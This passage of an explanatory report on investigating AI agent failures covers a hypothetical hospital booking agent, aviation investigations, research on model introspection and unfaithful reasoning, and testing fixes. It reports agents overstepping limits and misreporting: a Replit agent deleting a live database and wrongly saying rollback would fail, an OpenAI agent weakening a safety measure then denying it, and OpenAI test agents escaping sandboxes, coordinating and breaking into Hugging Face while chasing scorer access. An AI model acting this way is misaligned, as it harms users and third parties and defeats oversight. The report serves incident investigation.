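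NASA argues that the best way to learn why people did what they did "seems to be to simply ask the participants". The person reporting an event took part in it, remembers at least some of it, and can describe what they saw and were trying to do, which flight data may not show.

People also need a reason to be candid. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had NASA collect safety reports so that reporters would stay anonymous and more people would report, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for many unintentional violations if the person filed a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

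ASRS reports still reflect the biases and fears of the people who write them, and NASA warns that they are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. People are also better at describing what they saw than at explaining their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research showing that people often confabulate, sincerely giving false explanations of their own behaviour. This problem is much worse with language models.

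### What the user, the company and the developer know

The user saw the agent's output but not how the system produced it. In the hospital's case, only the patient can say what she wanted, and that determines whether there was a failure at all. The hospital should ask her:

- What did you want to happen to the booking?
- What did the agent reply, and what did you take that to mean?
- Did you also phone the clinic or send another message?
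- When did you find out about the cancellation?

If the customer had phoned that morning to cancel her booking and later changed her mind, the agent may have acted on a correct record. Her theory about the cancellation is much less useful than her account of what she did, since she didn't see how the agent reached its decision. The clerk who sent the message again should be interviewed too, and can say exactly what they sent, when they sent it and whether anyone had changed the booking by then.

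The company that deploys an agent knows its instructions and tools. Good records show what the instructions were, but staff may be the only ones who know the reasons for them. Useful questions for the hospital's staff include:

- Who last changed the agent's instructions, and what problem were they trying to solve?
- What should the agent do when no other date is free?
- Do you ever cancel and rebook by hand because the tool for moving bookings is slow?
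- Have patients complained about this before without anyone logging it?

If staff do cancel and rebook by hand, the investigator would want to check whether anybody had told the agent to do the same.

The developer's staff know how they trained the model, but they did not witness the event. The hospital could ask them:

- What changed between this version and the previous one?
- Did tests before release show similar errors?
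- Did training reward the model for finishing a task when it should have stopped to ask?
- Have other customers reported the problem, and did the serving system have a fault that day?

The answers can suggest causes but cannot establish that any of them contributed to the failure in this run. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI's staff knew what they had changed but could not say which change was responsible.

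Both companies could also be harmed by the findings. NASA warns that when an organisation runs its own reporting system, concerns about liability can distort an investigation, and managers may be tempted to suppress unflattering information. Someone with no stake in the product and no power to punish should therefore conduct the interviews after a serious incident, as NASA does in aviation.

### Removing names when the transcript is the evidence

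NASA can remove the pilot's name from a report because the name did not affect the event. But the hospital's agent processed the patient's name and phone number as part of its context, so removing them could remove the cause of the failure.

The interview and the transcript therefore need different treatment. The hospital can follow NASA's order for its interview notes by calling the patient, adding her answers to the record, and then removing her name. The exact transcript should stay in sealed storage, along with the link between it and the notes. Otherwise, a reader could match a distinctive phrase in the notes to the transcript and identify her.

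If outside investigators need a copy of the transcript, the hospital can replace names and numbers with realistic substitutes and then check that the agent still behaves the same way. Suppose the original transcript leads to a cancellation in 25 of 100 new runs. If the altered transcript also leads to about 25, outsiders can use it for most experiments. If it leads to none, the surname or the phone number probably contributed to the failure. That is useful to know, but it means the altered transcript can't replace the original.

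### What a model can know about its own run

If the hospital opens a new session and asks the model why it cancelled the operation, the model has no memory of the event, because its weights did not change during the run and the new context does not include the transcript. Unless the agent saved notes that the software loads into the new session, the model can only produce a plausible answer, and it might also explain a cancellation that never happened.

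Restoring the transcript lets the model read what it did, but that does not mean it remembers why. If the model answers that it thought the patient no longer wanted the operation, it may only be paraphrasing its chain of thought, which any investigator could read.

The model may have one advantage over other readers of the saved text. When it processes that text, it recomputes almost the same internal vectors it had during the run, including those from when it chose "cancel", and its later calculations can draw on them. It may therefore have access to some information about the cause, but whether its explanations use that information is an open question. Researchers call the ability to report on one's own internal states introspection.

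Agents also make false statements about simple facts. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback to an earlier version would not work, but that he was able to recover the data. If he had believed the agent, he might not have tried.

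The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. A person might apologise this way, but the statement isn't evidence that anything like panic occurred in the model. It does suggest that the empty results led to the deletion, which an investigator could test by replacing them with normal ones, resampling, and seeing whether the agent still deletes the database.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened a safety measure during routine work and then falsely told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. A false denial alone does not show whether it was deliberate or the model misread its own earlier steps. Either way, an investigator should check the statement against the affected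 system before asking the agent for its reasons.

### How much the written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought differs from an interview because the model writes it before it acts. The action depends partly on that text, so the reasoning can be part of the cause. But it can leave out something that influenced the result.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes models that used planted hints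 but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' responses to ordinary test questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that logically required different ones and changing its reasoning to fit. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that also found reasoning models substantially more faithful, although that comparison tested only one kind of hint.

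The hospital can therefore treat anything in its agent's chain of thought as a lead, but it shouldn't rule out a cause just because the agent didn't mention it.

### Explanations given afterwards

A model's description of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Explanations like that are common in the text that models learn from. The hospital's agent might likewise describe how a careful booking clerk would decide, regardless of how it made its own decision.

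Anthropic also tested introspection more directly in experiments first published in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a vector representing a concept, such as "dust", to a model's internal calculations and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". The best-performing models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

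Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an incident interview. He put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's calculations before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional. Adding the vector after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. But the model also invented a reason for having thought of the word. Investigators may therefore get real information by asking a model whether it meant to do something, even if the explanation it gives is made up.

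Singh and colleagues doubt that the injection experiments show even this much self-knowledge. They added a third condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its internal calculations. Four open models often reported an injection even after the researchers had explained the difference. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues had no access to the internals of the Claude models that Lindsey used, so they could not test them.

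OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more reliable through training. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the original answer, much like the FAA's waiver. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average. Confessions could help a company find failures that no user has noticed. They are less useful for honest mistakes, because an agent that misread "move" as "cancel" would report that it had done as the patient asked.

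### The best evidence for and against self-explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do next. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If the accuracy of these predictions is A without the explanation and B with it, the score is

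(B − A) / (1 − A),

which is the net share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects. An improvement from 80% to 86%, for example, scores 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so they were useful on average. But 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although an investigator who had accepted its stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

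Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the others it fell by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, another capable model that had seen only the question and the answer could still provide most of the benefit.

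Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no such advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, each to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Models trained to give open-ended explanations instead often made confident, specific claims that were wrong.

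Larger models may be better at describing their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have some privileged access to their own behaviour, although performance does not carry over easily from one task to another. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate its own internal state on a numerical scale disturbed the state researchers were trying to measure.

Investigators who have a model's weights may eventually be able to tell which of its self-reports to trust. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on a decision task until some could accurately report the preferences they had learned. In those models, the parts of the network that influenced the decision were more similar to the parts that influenced the report. So far, this has worked only in a restricted experimental setting.

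Even in the favourable results, the explanations are wrong often enough that the hospital can't rely on one without testing it, though enough are right to make collecting them worthwhile.

### A procedure for questioning the model

The hospital should restore the exact context with the real tools disconnected, as it would for a replay, and then add its question after the point where the agent acted. The first question should have an answer the hospital can check, such as which tool the agent called and for which booking. If the model gets that wrong, the hospital has little reason to trust it on anything harder.

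Next, the hospital asks about the cause in several neutral wordings, such as "Which part of the context led to the cancellation?" and "What would have had to be different for you to move the booking?" It can also suggest a cause it knows to be false and see whether the model agrees. Or it can take a run in which the agent moved the booking correctly and ask the model why it cancelled the booking. If the model explains a cancellation that never happened, its explanations of the real one are weaker evidence.

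Each answer is one random draw, so the hospital should sample many answers to each wording of the question and group them by suggested cause. It can also give the transcript to a different model, as the independent evaluator METR did when it used AI agents as analysts in the Hugging Face case. The source of a hypothesis doesn't matter if the hospital is going to test it.

Investigators can test an explanation by changing the factor it names and resampling from the point before the agent acted. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated version of this test. In their example, the model Gemma was explaining a short program, and in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers that a function would return. An investigating agent suspected that the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled Gemma. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.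 A full investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2.

Suppose the hospital tries this on a context that leads to a wrong cancellation in about a quarter of runs. It collects 200 explanations from the model and tests the three most common, with these invented results.

| Cause named by the model | Answers naming it | Change made for the test | Cancellations in 100 new runs |
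|---|---|---|---|
| None (original context) | – | None | 25 |
| The cancellation tool's description was unclear | 120 | Clearer description | 24 |
| The calendar showed no free dates | 50 | Three free dates added | 27 |
| The patient wrote "I can't do the 14th any more" | 20 | "Please move my operation from the 14th" | 1 |

The tool's description came up most often in the model's answers, but changing it made no clear difference. Changing the patient's sentence almost eliminated the failure, although only a tenth of the answers had mentioned it. Counting answers shows what the model tends to write about the failure, which may have little to do with its cause.

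The hospital should still be careful about discarding the other two explanations. If two factors can each cause the failure alone, removing only one may change nothing, so the hospital should also test removing both. The new sentence differs from the old one in several ways, so the hospital could try smaller edits, such as deleting only "any more", to find out which words matter. If the original patient's context leads to a cancellation only once in 2,000 runs, each edit will need far more than 100 runs.

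## Recommending a fix and testing whether it worked

Investigators can sometimes recommend a good fix without finding out what set off a failure. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

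### A fix without a known trigger

The aircraft had three sensor units that supplied its computers with airspeed, altitude and other measurements. One unit started sending brief false values, or spikes, among correct ones. Some spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft can stall if this angle gets too large, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they detect a dangerous value.

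The computers had a filter against false values. When one unit's reading differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading as valid, so a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first got through. The ATSB knew of only three cases of the sensor fault in more than 128 million hours of operation, and one resulting dive in more than 28 million flight hours.

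Nobody could reproduce the fault. Engineers heated and shook the unit, varied its power supply, exposed it to strong radio signals and X-rayed its circuit boards. In May 2009 the same aircraft flew for almost 11 hours with measuring equipment aboard, including about two hours near a naval radio station that had attracted public suspicion. The ATSB concluded that software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and radio interference were all unlikely triggers. It could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had disrupted a chip, partly because testing the units for this was not feasible.

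The rest of the causal chain was easier to establish. The flight recorders had saved data from the faulty unit, and Airbus simulations confirmed that spikes of the recorded size could make the computers pitch the aircraft down as they had during the flight.

Airbus issued a first fix after eight days. If a certain fault message appeared, pilots had to switch off both halves of the affected unit. On 27 December the fault occurred on another Qantas A330, and within 28 seconds the crew switched off the half that supplied air data. That half had sent no false angles by then, so nobody can know whether the procedure prevented a second dive. But the other half kept transmitting after the crew had tried to switch it off, and Airbus revised the procedure a week later.

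The lasting fix was a new filter. It has no 1.2-second gap, and it ignores a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if the unit's angle readings become erratic. All of Qantas's A330s had it by November 2009. The manufacturer of the sensor units could not find the fault, so it improved the units' self-checks instead.

None of this required knowing why the unit produced spikes. Engineers needed a record of what it had sent, downstream software they could read and test, and a way to fly safely without the unit. The hospital has close equivalents. Its transcripts record the agent's tool calls, ordinary code carries out those calls, and a clerk can handle any booking the code refuses.

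The false angles on Flight 72 were within the permitted range, so a simple range check would have missed them. The filter could detect most of them only because two other units were measuring the same thing. A wrong call to the cancellation tool also looks exactly like a right one, but the hospital has no second measurement of what the patient wants.

It could run the agent three times on each request and follow the majority. This works well if every request has the same small risk. With a failure rate of p per run, at least two of three runs fail with probability

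3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which turns 1 in 2,000 into about 1 in 1.3 million. But if a confusing phrase makes the agent cancel 25% of the time, the majority will still be wrong 16% of the time. All three runs use the same weights and read the same message, so they tend to fail together. The patient is a much better second source.

### What investigators need to know for each fix

The table orders possible fixes for an AI failure by how much of the cause investigators have to understand first, starting with the least.

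| Fix | Example at the hospital | What investigators need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Clerks handle every request | That the harm outweighs the benefit of the agent |
| Limits on what the agent may do | The agent loses its cancellation tool | Which action does the harm |
| Human confirmation | The patient confirms each cancellation | Which action does the harm, and who can recognise a mistake |
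| Filter | Software sends messages with certain phrases to a clerk | What the failures have in common |
| Changed instructions | "Cancel only if the patient wants no new date" | Roughly what the model gets wrong, and whether it follows the new instruction |
| Further training | The provider trains the model on similar requests with correct responses | What correct behaviour is across a wide range of cases |
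| Removal of a reward or data | The provider stops rewarding the model for closing requests quickly | Which part of training produced the behaviour |

The hospital can take away the cancellation tool on the day of the first complaint, before anyone opens a transcript. *RCA2*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide to investigating harm to patients, similarly advises hospitals to make the situation safe while the formal analysis continues. The last two fixes in the table are usually available only to the model's developer. Removing a reward or training data normally helps only models trained afterwards.

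Many hospitals also rank fixes by how likely they are to work, using categories developed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong actions change equipment or surroundings so that safety depends less on what people do. One example in IHI's *Action Hierarchy Tool* is replacing revolving doors with sliding ones to reduce patient falls. Weak actions, such as training, warnings, new policies and double checks, rely on people to remember or notice something. Hospitals often need them, but they are unlikely to be enough on their own, according to *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals.

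Investigations often produce weak recommendations. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. They rated 43% of the recommendations as weak and 51% as medium, leaving about 6% as strong. One strong recommendation was to alter an electronic form so that only a doctor above a certain grade could authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call. A weak one was for staff to share what they had learned. An earlier review, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, found that fewer than 7% of recommendations were strong.

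Bowditch and colleagues link the weak recommendations to the causes investigators looked for. Almost half of the contributing factors concerned the people involved in the incident, and an investigator who blames a nurse's mistake will tend to recommend training for nurses. Someone who concludes that an agent "misread the message" will probably be just as quick to recommend adding a sentence to its instructions. This is easy to do within the hour, but the new sentence, like a memo to staff, works only if the reader follows it every time.

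A human double check is less safe than it looks. If the agent also handles 4,000 genuine cancellation requests a month, a clerk who has to approve every cancellation will see 4,020, of which 20 are wrong. After approving 200 correct ones in a row, the clerk may well stop reading them carefully. It would be better to ask the patient, who knows whether she wants to cancel and sees only one request. A stronger safeguard is to build the rule into the booking software, so that the agent can't release a slot until the patient has a new date or has confirmed that she doesn't want one.

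Further training of a model doesn't fit this ranking well. A change to a model's weights applies to every copy until the next version, whereas staff forget their training and new staff never had it. But a trainer can check what a nurse learned by asking them to explain the new procedure, and a developer has no equally simple way to check what a model learned from the examples.

The ranking reflects judgement about which actions are likely to last, and Bowditch and colleagues note little evidence that investigations in healthcare have reduced harm. Choosing a strong action is a sensible start, but the hospital still has to measure the result.

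### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to show that a fix has cut the failure rate from 1 in 2,000 to below 1 in 20,000. For 95% confidence, the rule of three gives the number of runs that must all succeed:

n = 3 × 20,000 = 60,000.

A fix that only just meets the target will almost always fail this test. The table shows the chance of passing, (1 − p)^60,000, for several true failure rates p.

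| True failure rate after the fix | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 94% |

If one of the 60,000 runs fails, the hospital can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 12,600. It could plan for this by allowing one failure from the start, which raises the number of runs needed to about 95,000. It has to choose the rule before the test, because anyone who keeps extending a test until the result looks good will eventually approve a bad fix.

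Sometimes the hospital will want to know only whether a fix helped. It then has to compare two measured rates, and both are uncertain. If the rate is p₁ before the fix and p₂ after it, the number of runs needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real. To detect a fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, the hospital needs

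n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00075 / 0.00025² ≈ 94,000

runs before the fix and as many after it. That may seem excessive, but 94,000 runs at the old rate contain only about 47 failures, and at the new rate about 24. At 5,000 tokens per run, the two sets together would use almost a billion tokens.

#### Live traffic

The hospital receives 40,000 rescheduling requests a month, so ordinary use will produce 60,000 runs in six weeks and 94,000 in about ten. These requests cost nothing extra and come from real patients, so there is no artificial test for the model to recognise. The hospital should count failures using its database rather than complaints.

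The drawback is that every failure affects someone. If the fix only halves the rate, the hospital will wrongly cancel about 24 operations while finding this out. It can avoid most of that harm by putting a confirmation step in front of the cancellation tool and counting the wrong cancellations the agent attempts.

Comparing one month with the next can also mislead. At a constant rate of 1 in 2,000, the monthly total will usually fall between 12 and 29. Hospitals are most likely to act after a bad month, and the next month is likely to be better whatever they do. With the confirmation step in place, the hospital could send each request to the old or new version at random over the same weeks, so that both versions get the same mix of patients and the same server load.

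#### Harder test cases

Rates are much easier to compare when failures are common. In an earlier example, one message in 1,000 contained a confusing phrase that made the agent cancel 25% of the time. To detect a halving of that 25% rate, the hospital needs only about 150 runs before the fix and 150 after it. To show that the rate has fallen below 2.5%, it needs about 120 runs without a failure.

The result applies only to messages with that phrase. In the example they caused half the wrong cancellations, so even a perfect fix for them would lower the overall rate only to 1 in 4,000. To estimate the overall rate, the hospital has to weight each kind of message by how common it is:

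overall rate = 0.001 × (rate with the phrase) + 0.999 × (rate without it).

The second term still takes tens of thousands of runs to measure. Hard cases are therefore most useful for rejecting bad fixes quickly. A new instruction that leaves the 25% unchanged is not worth testing on 60,000 ordinary requests.

#### Saved contexts

The hospital could also test the fix on the contexts of past failures. This is useful if it resamples each context many times with both the old and the new version, but running each one only once with the new version can be misleading. In that example, only half of the 20 wrong cancellations came from messages with the confusing phrase, and the old version handles even those messages correctly three times in four. If the hospital changed nothing and ran all 20 again, it would expect 17 or 18 to go right, which a vendor could present as a fix that works nearly 90%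 of the time.

Resampling saves the most work when the investigator knows which step the fix should change. For example, if the agent wrongly wrote that the patient "no longer wants" her operation, the test can start just before that sentence and stop once the agent has chosen a tool. If the fix changes how the agent reads the original message, the test has to start from that message.

### How a fix can mislead

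A fix may work only for the wording that investigators tested. Suppose the hospital adds the instruction "If a patient can't do a date any more, move the booking." The agent might then handle the original message correctly in all 1,000 runs but still cancel when somebody writes "the 14th is no good now". Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed failure rates considerably, so the hospital should set aside a varied collection of real messages for testing and keep them from the people designing the fix.

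The A330 filter shows that this also happens in careful engineering. The version that failed on Flight 72 was itself a fix, which Airbus designed in the early 1990s after flight tests revealed a problem with the original. The ATSB found that the new design was tested in the situation that had prompted the change and with a set of previously identified tests. None of these tests included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because nobody had thought of that case. The gap went unnoticed for about 16 years of airline service.

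A fix may also replace one failure with another. An agent that can't release a slot without booking a new date might book one that the patient never agreed to. Wrong cancellations would fall to zero, but patients would miss operations they didn't know about. An agent with stricter instructions might refuse people who do want to cancel. The makers of the A330's sensor units had a milder version of this problem. Their first designs for better self-checks slowed the unit's other work, so they had to choose a different design.

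Tests for side effects often take relatively few runs because the outcomes are common. If the agent currently fails to complete 1% of genuine cancellation requests, about 2,300 runs with each version are enough to detect a rise to 2%. The hospital should compare the mix of moves, cancellations, questions and refusals before and after the change, and have someone read a sample of the new bookings.

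Even a fix that removes the right cause can come too late for the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training, and filtered out training data that contained the creatures' names.

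Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 once the Nerdy personality was gone, and the problem would have seemed solved to anyone who checked only that model. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. When employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid them. The instruction only suppresses the habit, which is still in the weights, and OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back.

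The same thing could happen with a dangerous behaviour. When a provider says it has removed the cause of a failure, the hospital should ask which models were already in training at the time. The hospital should also keep the contexts that led to failures and resample them with every new version before switching to it. A fix that exists only as an instruction in the system prompt needs particular care, because someone who tidies the prompt a year later may delete it without knowing why it was there.

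### Findings and recommendations as rates

The ATSB stated how certain it was of its conclusions about Flight 72. It was "very likely" that the fault involved the way one processor packaged its data, and the trigger was "probably not" any of the five kinds the ATSB had tested. Investigators of AI failures can often express their uncertainty in numbers, because they can repeat the decision.

The numbers also help decide what counts as a contributing factor. ICAO's definition requires only that the accident would have been less probable without it. ATSB's is usually stricter, since in the most direct case the accident "would probably not have occurred" without the factor. Suppose a condition raises the failure rate from p₀ to p₁, with everything else held the same. Then, of the failures that happen with the condition present, the share that would not have happened without it is at least

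1 − p₀/p₁.

ICAO's definition covers any condition that raises the rate. A condition is certain to meet the stricter test if it more than doubles the rate, because it then adds more than half of the failures. In the earlier experiment on one context, a clearer request from the patient cut cancellations from 25 in 100 runs to 1, so the unclear request added 96% of them. Counts this small are also compatible with a share of about 75%, but either figure justifies "probably".

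An ordinary report on the hospital's incident might find that "the agent cancelled the operation because it misunderstood the patient" and recommend that "the hospital should clarify the agent's instructions". Nobody could check either statement. With the invented results from this example, the finding could read:

In one month the agent wrongly cancelled 20 of the 40,000 operations that patients had asked to move, or 1 in 2,000 (95% interval: 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 1,300). When investigators ran the agent 100 times from the saved context of one of these 20 cases, it cancelled the operation in 25 runs (17% to 35%). When they replaced the patient's sentence with an explicit request to move the booking, it cancelled in 1 run of 100 (0.03% to 5%). The original wording probably contributed to this cancellation. Investigators do not know why the model responds to it this way, or how many of the other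 19 cancellations had the same cause.

The recommendation could read:

> Within two weeks, the hospital should change its booking software so that the agent cannot release a slot until the patient has agreed to a new date or confirmed that she does not want one. The target is fewer than 1 wrong cancellation in 20,000 rescheduling requests. If there are none in the first 60,000 requests after the change, the hospital can be 95% confident that it has met the target. It should also check that the agent completes at least 98% of genuine cancellation requests, and restart both counts whenever the provider changes the model.

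This version is longer and less satisfying to read, since it makes clear that the investigators explained only one of the 20 cases. But it commits the hospital to a result, and its recommended fix does not depend on explaining the other 19.

### Checking that the fix was made

A recommendation may never be carried out. The ATSB can require a written response within 90 days, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. For hospitals, the American Society for Health Care Risk Management's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025) advises a meeting within 60 days of the investigation's final meeting to review the data, deal with unfinished actions and design new ones if necessary. It also advises later audits to confirm that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months. If the hospital made the change promptly, its 60,000 requests would arrive in time for the 60-day meeting, but an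 audit after 18 months would probably involve a different model.

AI developers have no general duty of this kind. In its September 2026 brief, GovAI proposes that lawmakers require developers to plan fixes for failures that come to light, with follow-up to make sure they carry out the changes. It also wants the lessons shared across the industry. Other companies' models may fail in the same way.

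A follow-up can check whether a fix was carried out or whether it worked. The Joint Commission calls these process measures and outcome measures. An inspector using only process measures at OpenAI in late March 2026 could have confirmed that the personality had been retired, the reward removed and the data filtered, as the goblin plan required, yet GPT-5.5 would still have had the habit. A useful plan would therefore also state the target failure rate, the test that will measure it and every model the plan covers, including those already in training.

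## The investigation of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, is the most fully documented AI incident so far. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a closed test environment, on a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. To pass, it had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a piece of hidden data called a "flag".

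Starting on 8 July, OpenAI agents got out of their test environments, found one another through a shared internal service and used part of it as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of their outside inquiry the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

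### Seven questions and six days

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and questioned nine of its researchers. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of API credits, which they used to have AI agents analyse the data. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
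- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question and set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR had reason to ask about a pattern because, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

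On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators later drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

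For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple text search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators sampled another 100 messages from the board. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and found the likely author of six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. "Well over" is a little strong, because with one miss in 100, about 5% of the activity could still have been missing, but the set was clearly far more complete than before. The check worked because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately.

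### Rebuilding the sequence

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the action times in the time available. The investigators therefore searched for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

Suppose an agent checks the time at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 19 other entries in between. The method spaces the entries evenly, so it puts the fifth at 14:02:30. If one of those actions took eight minutes, the estimate could be wrong by several minutes.

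To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy where they are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

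Because the investigators knew roughly when each post was written and which agent wrote it, they could trace a discovery from the agent that made it to the agents that used it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent obtained files from a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated this and posted the result, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

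At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was.

### What the agents were after

The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour and label every motive in the transcripts' written reasoning. Of the 100 agents, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer (the program that would mark their work) or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Nobody had time to check these labels closely.

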